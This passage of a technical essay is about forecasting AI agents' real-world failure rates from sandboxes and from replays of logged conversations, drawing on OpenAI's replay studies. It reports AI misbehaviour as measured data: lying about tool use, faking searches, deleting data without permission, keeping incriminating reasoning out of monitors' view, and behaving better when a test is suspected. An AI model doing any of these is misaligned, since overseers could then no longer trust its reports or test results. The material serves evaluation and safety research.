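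The shop could get an excellent estimate from this sandbox if it knew that the copy was perfect. The paired correction uses no prior assumption about the copy's accuracy, so the shop has to estimate the size of the error from real failures, and it needs almost as many of them as it would without the sandbox.

A related limit applies when an AI model grades another model's answers. Here, human labels correspond to real trials and AI grades correspond to simulated results. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the grader is no more accurate than the model under test, correcting the grader's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice.

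### Concentrating real trials on flagged cases

The 9% limit applies to real trials chosen at random from all cases. The shop could instead run each incoming request through the sandbox first, let the agent handle the flagged requests, and give the others to staff. If 10% of requests are flagged and 10% of those fail in reality, the failure rate is

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0 = 1%.

If all n trials are on flagged requests, the variance of this estimate is 0.10² × 0.10 × 0.90/n = 0.0009/n. With random trials it is 0.0099/n, eleven times as large, so about 90 flagged trials would be as informative as 1,000 random ones. The shop would see about nine or ten failures either way, so the gain comes from skipping requests that would almost certainly have succeeded.

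All this assumes that unflagged requests never fail. Suppose instead that 0.2% of them fail, along with 8.2% of flagged requests. If 10% of requests are flagged, the overall failure rate is still 1%, but a team that tests only flagged requests will estimate 0.82%, however many trials it runs.

Checking the unflagged requests can soon take as many real trials as the simulation avoided. By the rule of three, 300 unflagged trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1% among unflagged requests, which is 0.9% of all requests. To lower that bound to 0.1% of all requests, the shop would need about 2,700 unflagged trials without a failure.

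Statisticians call this division of cases stratified sampling. The most efficient plan, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group trials in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. With hidden failures at 0.2%, the plan would assign about 60% of the trials to unflagged requests and reduce the variance by a factor of 2.2, not 11. The shop would need a reasonable estimate of the hidden failure rate before designing the plan.

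Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, found a similar range of gains from using predictions of error to choose which images to label when testing image classifiers. The best methods needed about a tenth as many labels on one dataset and saved none on another. The gains were large only where the predictions of error were accurate. Once the images were grouped well, adding a difference correction helped little, since both methods use the same predictions.

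A developer can also choose each real trial based on the results of earlier ones. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, did this for a robot arm with varying object positions, table heights and camera views. After each trial, a statistical model predicted the robot's score in every remaining arrangement, and the next trial used one that would be especially informative. In tests against 2,331 real runs, this method typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with random selection. They aimed to map performance across a fixed set of arrangements, so a developer would still need to know how often each arrangement occurs in use.

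Importance sampling is a compromise in which the shop runs real trials on a larger share of flagged requests than unflagged ones, then weights the failures to correct for the difference. If each flagged request has a 1 in 2 chance of a real trial and each unflagged request has a 1 in 100 chance, a failure on a flagged request counts as 2 failures and a failure on an unflagged request counts as 100. The estimate is unbiased, but a single failure on an unflagged request can change it greatly, so the shop still needs many unflagged trials for a stable result.

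### Random draws from the deployment population

All these guarantees require real trials drawn at random from the deployment population, or with known selection probabilities that the estimate takes into account. Suppose the shop limits its pilot to orders under £50 to avoid expensive mistakes. The real failure rate is 8 percentage points above the sandbox rate on these orders and 20 points above it on larger orders, which make up half of all requests. The average difference is 14 points, but the pilot estimate will be 8. With more pilot trials, the interval will narrow around an estimate that is 6 points too low.

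Luo, Yang and colleagues note that developers often collect data from interesting or dangerous scenarios instead of typical ones. Pairing alone doesn't correct this, because a pair shows the sandbox's error only on the case the developer chose.

The sandbox-only cases must also come from the same population. Otherwise, the two sandbox terms in the proof don't cancel, and the estimate is wrong by the difference between the two populations' sandbox failure rates. If the shop replaced its 10,000 real requests with a stress-testing suite on which the agent fails 50% of the time in the sandbox, the estimate would rise from 28% to 58%.

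SureSim's robot tests may have a milder form of this problem. Badithela and colleagues had only about 120 real objects, so they took the additional simulated objects from an existing digital collection and removed those with no real counterpart. In the π₀ test with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the additional ones. The correction therefore lowers the estimated real score from 0.825 to about 0.78.

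This is an improvement if the digital collection better represents the objects that the robot will meet, but if it just contains harder objects, the correction adds an error that the confidence interval doesn't cover. Badithela and colleagues state that their method assumes both sets of objects come from the same population, and that applying it properly would require much larger collections of real objects with matching 3D models. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a later robot benchmark that uses the same estimator, avoids the problem in principle by drawing all the cases first, then choosing at random which ones to run on the real robot.

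X4Val shows how to use data from other populations safely, and it needs no paired trials. It trains a neural network on plentiful data from those populations to predict real outcomes from easy-to-collect information about each case, such as a photograph of the scene. The network's predictions then replace the sandbox results in the difference formula, which uses only cases from the deployment population.

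In one test, Luo, Watson and colleagues estimated how accurately a driving program trained in the United States would plan its path in Germany. They trained the network mainly on American results, corrected it with German ones, and applied it to about 87,000 further German scenes. The variance of the estimate was 15 to 20% lower than with the German results alone. In another test, they used results from five earlier versions of a driving program to help evaluate the latest, and the variance fell by 38%, although they used a computationally intensive simulation in place of real-world trials.

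The shop could train a similar network on old conversations to predict failures from a customer's first message. It would still need the new agent's results on a random sample of current requests to estimate how large the correction should be. The earlier agents' results can only make that estimate more precise.

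## Forecasting chatbot misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a large random sample of real cases in its logs. It can build the sandbox for its next model from those logs, so the users' messages are real and only the replies are new. Williams and colleagues did this for three successive releases of the reasoning model in ChatGPT and published the forecast rates and the rates they measured after release.

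### How replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
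5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

Here, r(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X answers conversations that users had with model Y, and r(X) is the failure rate in X's own deployment. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2.

The refund shop could do the same with its current agent's logs. Unusual requests and short messages would appear about as often as real customers send them, so the shop wouldn't have to infer those rates. Replay therefore avoids much of the input mismatch that the earlier methods had to estimate, as long as next month's customers resemble last month's.

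The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model didn't do. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. A GPT-5 model graded every reply.

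Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will stay where it was under the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's stress-testing suite of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn a suite score x into a production rate q, they fitted a line for each category,

log q = α log x + β,

to the results of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for a line with two coefficients. In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies on the suite, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 turns in production. The measured rate was 11.4.

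### Predicting the direction of change

Replay usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In the nine categories that the suite covers, 13 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these changes, and the suite did so for 7. Across all tracked categories, replay was right for 84% of the large changes.

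The suite's score slightly understates its accuracy, because three of its six misses were for extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe and a tie counted as a miss. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the suite seven. For the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, replay was right 8 times and the suite 9, so neither did much better than chance.

Before release, a developer knows only which changes the replay predicts, not which rates will change a lot. In the published figures for the same nine categories, replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is still a useful record, though two of the three releases were retrospective tests.

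### Predicting the rate

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reproduces this pattern will have a high correlation. Dividing every forecast by five would also leave the correlation unchanged. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error factor of about 1.5 for both.

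The two approaches went wrong in different places, as some of the GPT-5.4 results show (rates are per 100,000 turns):

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | Error factor, replay | Error factor, old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
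| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Compared with GPT-5.2's measured rate, it implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

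Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

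Replay had a smaller error factor than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Part of this difference is automatic, because using the old rate as the forecast must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Williams and colleagues also suspect that their pipeline has a fixed bias, which would worsen replay's forecasts most, relative to the old rates, where those rates were already nearly right.

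Their formal comparison used a different score, the negative log-likelihood. If the graders flag K of N real replies and the forecast was p, the score per reply is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

A forecast gets a low (better) score if it made the observed count likely. Averaged over the 20 categories, replay scored slightly worse than the old rates. To test the difference, Williams and colleagues recalculated the average difference for every possible combination of signs for the 20 category differences. About 66% of these averages were at least as favourable to replay as the real one (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that replay is more accurate overall.

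The score depends mostly on common categories, since rare ones contribute few flagged replies. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking count heavily against replay, lying about tools counts heavily in its favour, and the other 17 categories nearly cancel out. The score therefore mostly reflects how replay does on three kinds of behaviour, and a developer can learn little from it about a rare but serious one such as extremism.

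### What the team registered in advance

Preregistration means recording forecasts and tests before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release. But their measurement window opened on 12 March, seven days after deployment, which puts the release on 5 March. The one-day discrepancy matters little, because the conversations used to check the forecasts had not yet happened.

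After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They kept the same categories, measurement window and statistical tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcome even though they were made after release.

Once they had seen the results, they found two mistakes. They had calculated the suite's forecasts incorrectly, and correcting this made the suite more accurate. They had also recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which had made the old rates look worse than they were. Both corrections weakened the case for replay, as the win counts and p-values that Williams and colleagues give for each stage show:

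| Stage | Replay against old rates | Replay against stress-testing suite |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The final p-value for the suite is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine categories allow 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them favour replay at least as much as the real results do. Two more such assignments would have put the p-value above 0.05. Williams and colleagues say this comparison should no longer count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome. The March forecasts, the only ones from around the time of release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

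A more realistic simulation did not improve every forecast either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives a replay estimate of about 47 per 100,000 for harassment. The April forecast of 36.5 was further from the measured rate of 63.4. This comparison is rough because the two estimates may not have used identical grading.

The team also registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour above about 3 per 100,000, and its audit of production conversations found none. The audit, applied retrospectively, would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour the team knew of in the whole period, and it was fairly common, so detecting it is an easy test of the audit.

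### Separating environment error from input error

A replay forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example if a search tool returns different results. It can also fail because users have different conversations with the new model. After release, a developer can separate the two by changing one thing at a time:

1. Replay the new model on its own production conversations, which gives r(5.4 → 5.4). The model and the conversations are the same as in production, so apart from chance, any difference from r(5.4) comes from the environment.
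2. Keep the model and the simulated environment, but use the old model's conversations, which gives r(5.4 → 5.2). Any difference from r(5.4 → 5.4) comes from the conversations.
3. Multiply the two ratios to get the full error:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

Suppose the shop's new agent fails 6 times per 1,000 in production, 4 times per 1,000 when replayed on its own conversations, and 2 times per 1,000 when replayed on the old agent's conversations. The forecast from the old conversations is too low by a factor of 3, because the environment lowers it by a factor of 1.5 and the conversations lower it by another factor of 2. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the replay on the old conversations had given 6 failures per 1,000, the forecast would have been exactly right, even though the environment lowered it by a factor of 1.5 and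 the conversations raised it by the same factor.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment alone must therefore have made the calculator-hacking forecast at least eight times too low. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, a difference they say they have since removed.

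This is mostly encouraging for the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But the study measured input error between ordinary successive versions of one chatbot. The error could be much larger if a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, such as make purchases, because the old logs would contain no such requests.

Timing also affects the input error. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 measurements from mid-March. In a typical category, failure rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the chatbot's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but the variation still suggests that replaying the most recent conversations would work better than sampling from the whole period.

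OpenAI measured the environment error again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) by replaying GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. The median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the deception-related categories. Chance could explain most of the disallowed-content errors, but not several of the deception-related ones. OpenAI now predicts changes by comparing two replays, r(5.6 → 5.5) and r(5.5 → 5.5), so that any environment error common to both models cancels out.

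The GPT-5.5 forecasts could have provided a second blind test, but by July OpenAI had changed its pipeline so much that it judged a fair comparison with production rates impossible. To check its forecasts, a developer has to keep the old pipeline running long enough to make that comparison.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text of the conversation. Agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and send requests over the internet, and one task can involve hundreds of such steps. The files may have changed since the original conversation. An untested model with access to the live systems might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

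Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult four sources of information:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated tool call could get the same result as before
- a copy of the codebase from the time of the task, in which it could run commands
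- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also a language model, the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when it was produced without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it was produced with all four sources. Random guessing would give 50%.

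Access to the original conversation would help with the shop's double refunds, because a simulator can reproduce a payment timeout that appears in the log. This works less well if the new agent makes different calls, since the log doesn't show how the payment system would have responded to them.

A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. For example, a simulated payment system that never times out would look normal in almost every conversation. The result also depends on how good the judge is. Williams and colleagues alternated between improving the judge's instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds, which makes a weak judge less likely. The simulated version won 47.5% of the time in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and 42% in the GPT-5.6 tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge. A newer judge may detect more, so these percentages don't show whether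 the simulator got worse.

Comparing failure rates is a better test. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks with simulated tools, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were only just within the error bars of the real rates. Replay later predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size in real internal use. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting entirely from the old model's traffic.

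### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts had a mean error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

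This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Outsiders also have no access to the previous model's production rates, so they can't make the simplest alternative forecast. But accuracy varies widely between categories. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a wider comparison with five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For the six categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, the average error factor was about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme cases can dominate an average like this, but one would expect weaker forecasts in these categories because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

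Some of the graders use the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see either. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error factor in the deception-related categories from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error factor rose most where the grader had to judge what the model knew. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

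### Graders, missing traffic and single replies

The study compares one set of automated grades with another, so a forecast can match production closely even if both are wrong. False alarms can also make a poor forecast look good. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 replies in the forecast and 40 in production, an error factor of 4. If the grader also raises 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies in both the simulation and production, the measured rates will be 110 and 140, and the error factor will appear to be about 1.3.

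This can't be happening in the rarest categories. The measured rate of extremism under GPT-5.2 was below 1 per 100,000, so the grader can't have raised more false alarms than that. It could be happening for fabricated facts, which had a measured rate of 322 per 100,000. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader for this category is less precise than others. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations before replaying them creates false alarms, perhaps because the altered text no longer matches what the model says.

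Graders that read a model's reasoning will miss more failures if the model stops revealing its intentions there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from missed failures, although Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests.

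The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Besides business accounts and conversations with attachments, Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, use through the developer interface, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They checked the forecasts against traffic with the same exclusions, so they could not detect a different failure rate in the excluded traffic. If the covered 60% of use had a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 and the missing 40% had a rate of 30, the overall rate would be 18. A forecast of 10 would match the covered traffic exactly but be too low for overall use by a factor of 1.8.

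Finally, the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote any earlier ones. Suppose the shop's old agent always asks for the order number, while the new one sometimes guesses it and later refunds the wrong order. The new agent doesn't make this mistake in a replay that starts at the fifth message, because the old agent has already obtained the right number. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That is reassuring for ordinary chat, where most of their categories can occur in a single reply, but much less so for an agent whose early mistakes affect everything it does afterwards.

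## Whether a correction holds for the next system

A correction measured on one agent is useful only if it also works for the next. The rates published in OpenAI's replay study allow a rough test of whether corrections carry over from one release to the next, although Williams and colleagues did not run one. They report both production and replay rates for nine categories of disallowed content in each of three successive releases, which makes 27 forecasts.

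### Correcting with the old model's own replay

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI could measure the environment error by replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. If the environment distorts both models equally, the ratio of GPT-5.2's production rate to its replay rate also corrects the forecast for GPT-5.4:

corrected forecast = r(5.4 → 5.2) × r(5.2) / r(5.2 → 5.2).

In the hate category, GPT-5.2's rate was 17.8 per 100,000 turns in production and 14.3 in replay, a ratio of 1.24. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by this ratio raises it from 25.1 to 31.2. The measured rate was 39.0, so the correction reduces the error factor from 1.55 to 1.25.

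Williams and colleagues list two simulated rates for each release but don't define the first, and the calculation depends on what it means. The results below assume that it comes from replaying the old model on its own conversations, which fits the figures. It can't be the previous release's forecast, because the forecast for hate under GPT-5.1 was 20.2 and the first rate in the next pair is 37.9.

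The table gives geometric means, which suit error factors because they treat them as multipliers (errors of 1 and 4 average 2).

| Forecast | All 27 forecasts | Without extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, uncorrected | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| Replay, corrected | 1.66 | 1.49 |
| Old production rate, unchanged | 1.81 | 1.54 |

The correction improved 13 forecasts, worsened 13 and left one unchanged. The forecast for extremism, the rarest category, worsened most. GPT-5's production rate for that category was 0.1 per 100,000, or less than one case in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, and its replay rate was 0.7. Multiplying by the ratio of the two cut the forecast for GPT-5.1 from 1.3 to 0.2. The actual rate was 2.0, so the error factor rose from 1.5 to 10.8. The published rate of 0.1 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 before rounding, so rounding alone could put the corrected mean anywhere from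 1.64 to 1.71. The replay rates also include an added half-failure that the production rates lack, which matters only for categories this rare.

Leaving extremism out is reasonable, since nobody can estimate a ratio from less than one case. But that choice was made after seeing the results, and harassment accounts for two-thirds of the improvement that remains. When harassment is also left out, the mean falls only from 1.57 to 1.53.

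In categories other than extremism and harassment, the correction does little because the error was already small. The ratios between production and same-model replay in those categories all lie between 0.67 and 1.35. OpenAI's newer practice of comparing two replays relies on the same cancellation of errors, so it will probably help most in the few categories where the environment causes a large and steady error.

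### Carrying over the last forecast's error

A developer could also wait for the production results of one release, divide the production rate by the forecast, and multiply the next forecast by that ratio. This needs no extra simulation, and it would correct the whole error instead of just the part due to the environment. The table shows the ratio that each forecast would have needed.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
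|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Violence | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Correcting each forecast with the previous release's multiplier makes 14 of the 18 forecasts worse and raises the mean error factor from 1.76 to 2.46. Applying half the correction, on the logarithmic scale, still raises it to 2.03. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was exactly right at 15.9 per 100,000, but GPT-5.2's multiplier would have raised it to 64.

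If successive errors are about equally large, subtracting the previous error from the next one helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. Here the correlations between the logarithms of successive multipliers were about −0.5 and −0.6. Replay underestimated the rates of many categories for GPT-5.1 and then overestimated them for GPT-5.2.

A correction fitted to one system can make the forecast for the next one worse, as the hate category shows. The forecast for GPT-5.1, based on conversations with GPT-5, was 20.2. When GPT-5.1 was replayed on its own conversations, it scored 37.9, almost exactly its production rate of 38.0. The simulated environment was therefore accurate, and the error came from a change in what people were asking. The next forecast used those GPT-5.1 conversations and was too high, at 27.6 against a measured 17.8. Multiplying it by 1.9, the ratio of the production rate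 to the forecast for GPT-5.1, would have raised it further, to correct for a shift in traffic that the new conversations already contained.

Harassment is the exception, because replay underestimated it by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 every time. Carrying over the multiplier cuts the error factor from 1.9 to 1.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.7 to 1.10 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1's harassment rate was 34.2 in a replay of its own conversations and 70.4 in production, so the environment caused the underestimate, and it did so again at the next release. Harassment is also common enough to measure well, with about 110 cases in the GPT-5.2 sample. If every category's multiplier varied as much as the others' do, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one of the nine looking this steady. The stability is therefore probably real, but a developer looking at GPT-5.1 alone could not have known that harassment was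 the category to correct.

Within a category, the logarithm of the multiplier had a standard deviation of about 0.6 from release to release. A developer that averaged three earlier multipliers and applied the result to a fourth release should therefore expect a 95% range of

exp(1.96 × 0.6 × √(1 + 1/3)) ≈ 3.9,

or about a factor of four in either direction. Part of this spread is sampling noise, which larger samples would reduce. The rest reflects real changes in traffic, models and software. OpenAI also revised its pipeline during the period, and a multiplier measured with one version may not apply to the next.

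A cruder correction did slightly better. Averaged over all nine categories, the forecasts were too low by factors of 1.33, 1.42 and 1.34. Multiplying every forecast by the previous release's average would have reduced the mean error factor from 1.76 to 1.70. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual categories but ignores the real differences between them.

### A correction that carried over to an untested path

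Smart-home agents are a more encouraging case. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often a simulator approves an action that then fails in a real home, which they call a false clearance. They ran matching trials in a simulator and on real lights controlled by Home Assistant, a home-automation program. A camera independently checked the real lights, but they used its readings only after it had shown in that session that it could tell whether the light was on or off. If it couldn't, for example because of bright midday sun, they counted the trial as missing evidence, not as agreement.

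The result depended on the timing and method of the check. In one early test, an agent switched a light off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator passed all five trials, but the camera showed the light still on in all five. A little later, the light was off every time.

The main calibration data included 240 light trials that the simulator had cleared. In 42 of them (17.5%), the camera recorded a failure lasting less than a second, though every light eventually reached the right state. At delays of up to a quarter of a second, these failures occurred only when lights were being switched off.

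| Check | Calibration | New path, first round | New path, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| State read as the command returned | 240 of 240 failed | not tested | not tested |
| State reported by the software | 20 of 240 | 12 of 36 | 41 of 96 |
| Light seen by the camera | 42 of 240 | 7 of 36 | 31 of 96 |
| Final state | 0 of 240 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 96 |

Zhan and colleagues used the calibration runs to build a risk profile, with a separate failure probability for each combination of check, direction (on or off) and path through the system. If k of n cleared trials had failed, the estimate was (k + ½)/(n + 1), so 42 of 240 gives 17.6%. They then froze the profile and tested it on a path they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor switches a lamp. The clearances for this path came from the real control software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator. Because there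 was no physical data for the path, the profile used rates from broader groups of trials.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The profile's predictions scored 0.111 in the first round and 0.088 in the second. Trusting the earlier clearance, with an assumed risk of 1%, scored 0.191 and 0.317. Even someone who knew each round's overall failure rate in advance and predicted it for every trial would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. The profile also beat a simpler profile that ignored the type of check and the direction in all eleven sessions.

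This correction was fixed in advance and still worked, probably because the cause of the error carried over. A lamp takes much the same time to go dark whatever triggers it. Results from a rival predictor, which recorded how long each device took for each action, support this explanation. It beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions in the second round, when curtains kept the lighting steady.

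The evidence is still thin. All 132 trials on the new path took place in one home. In six of the eight later sessions, all twelve trials had the same result, so the eight sessions provide much less information than 96 independent trials would.

The correction also would not have worked everywhere. At two other sites with different equipment, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in the checks they could complete. The relays there update their reported state only after the device confirms the change, so there is no interval in which the report can be wrong. A developer applying the first home's figures to these sites would have predicted that every reading taken as the command returned would fail, but none did. Zhan and colleagues write that their estimates must be measured again if any of the conditions they were measured under changes.

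Checking against a second simulator did not help either. The second simulator gave the same result as the first in every case that both could evaluate, and it reported no failure in 21 of 120 trials in which the camera recorded one.

The size of the error also depended on the agent. One agent planned all its steps in advance, read the light's state immediately after its command, and got an outdated value in all 32 trials. Another reasoned between steps and finished late enough to read the updated state. The two agents would have needed different corrections, even though the home and the lights were the same.

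### When the model recognises the test

Timing is a simple way for an agent to change the mismatch. Language models can also change it by recognising a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a model can identify a test, whether it mentions the test in its reasoning, and whether it behaves differently as a result.

A model is now almost certain to recognise a conventional test as a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of them, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.4% of production conversations for tests, often because a user was trying out the model or doing schoolwork. OpenAI reports that the model judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests.

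Models mention tests much less often. GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8% of alignment-test runs and in 0.018% of production conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared stated awareness with signals inside six open models. The signals distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones but hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

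The effect of test awareness on behaviour is harder to establish. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that it had behaved better because it suspected a test.

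Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its failure rate by directly weakening its refusals. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the neurons whose activity changes most, up or down, when the open model QwQ-32B mentions a test. Holding 5,000 of them at their usual level almost stopped such remarks, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. The missing remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half of it occurred because the same neurons also promote refusal directly. A developer who suppresses awareness and treats the resulting failure rate as the deployment rate may therefore overestimate the deployment rate.

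Models that recognise a test do not always behave more safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* finds that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if real consequences seem absent. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that detecting a test and changing behaviour are weakly linked in open models, although its detailed analysis of behaviour covers just one model.

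### Why γ changes with the model

A little algebra shows what this does to a correction. Let a_s and a_d be the shares of sandbox runs and real uses that a model takes for tests. Let r_t be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test, and r_n its failure rate otherwise. If nothing else differs between the sandbox and deployment, then

real rate − sandbox rate = (a_s − a_d)(r_n − r_t).

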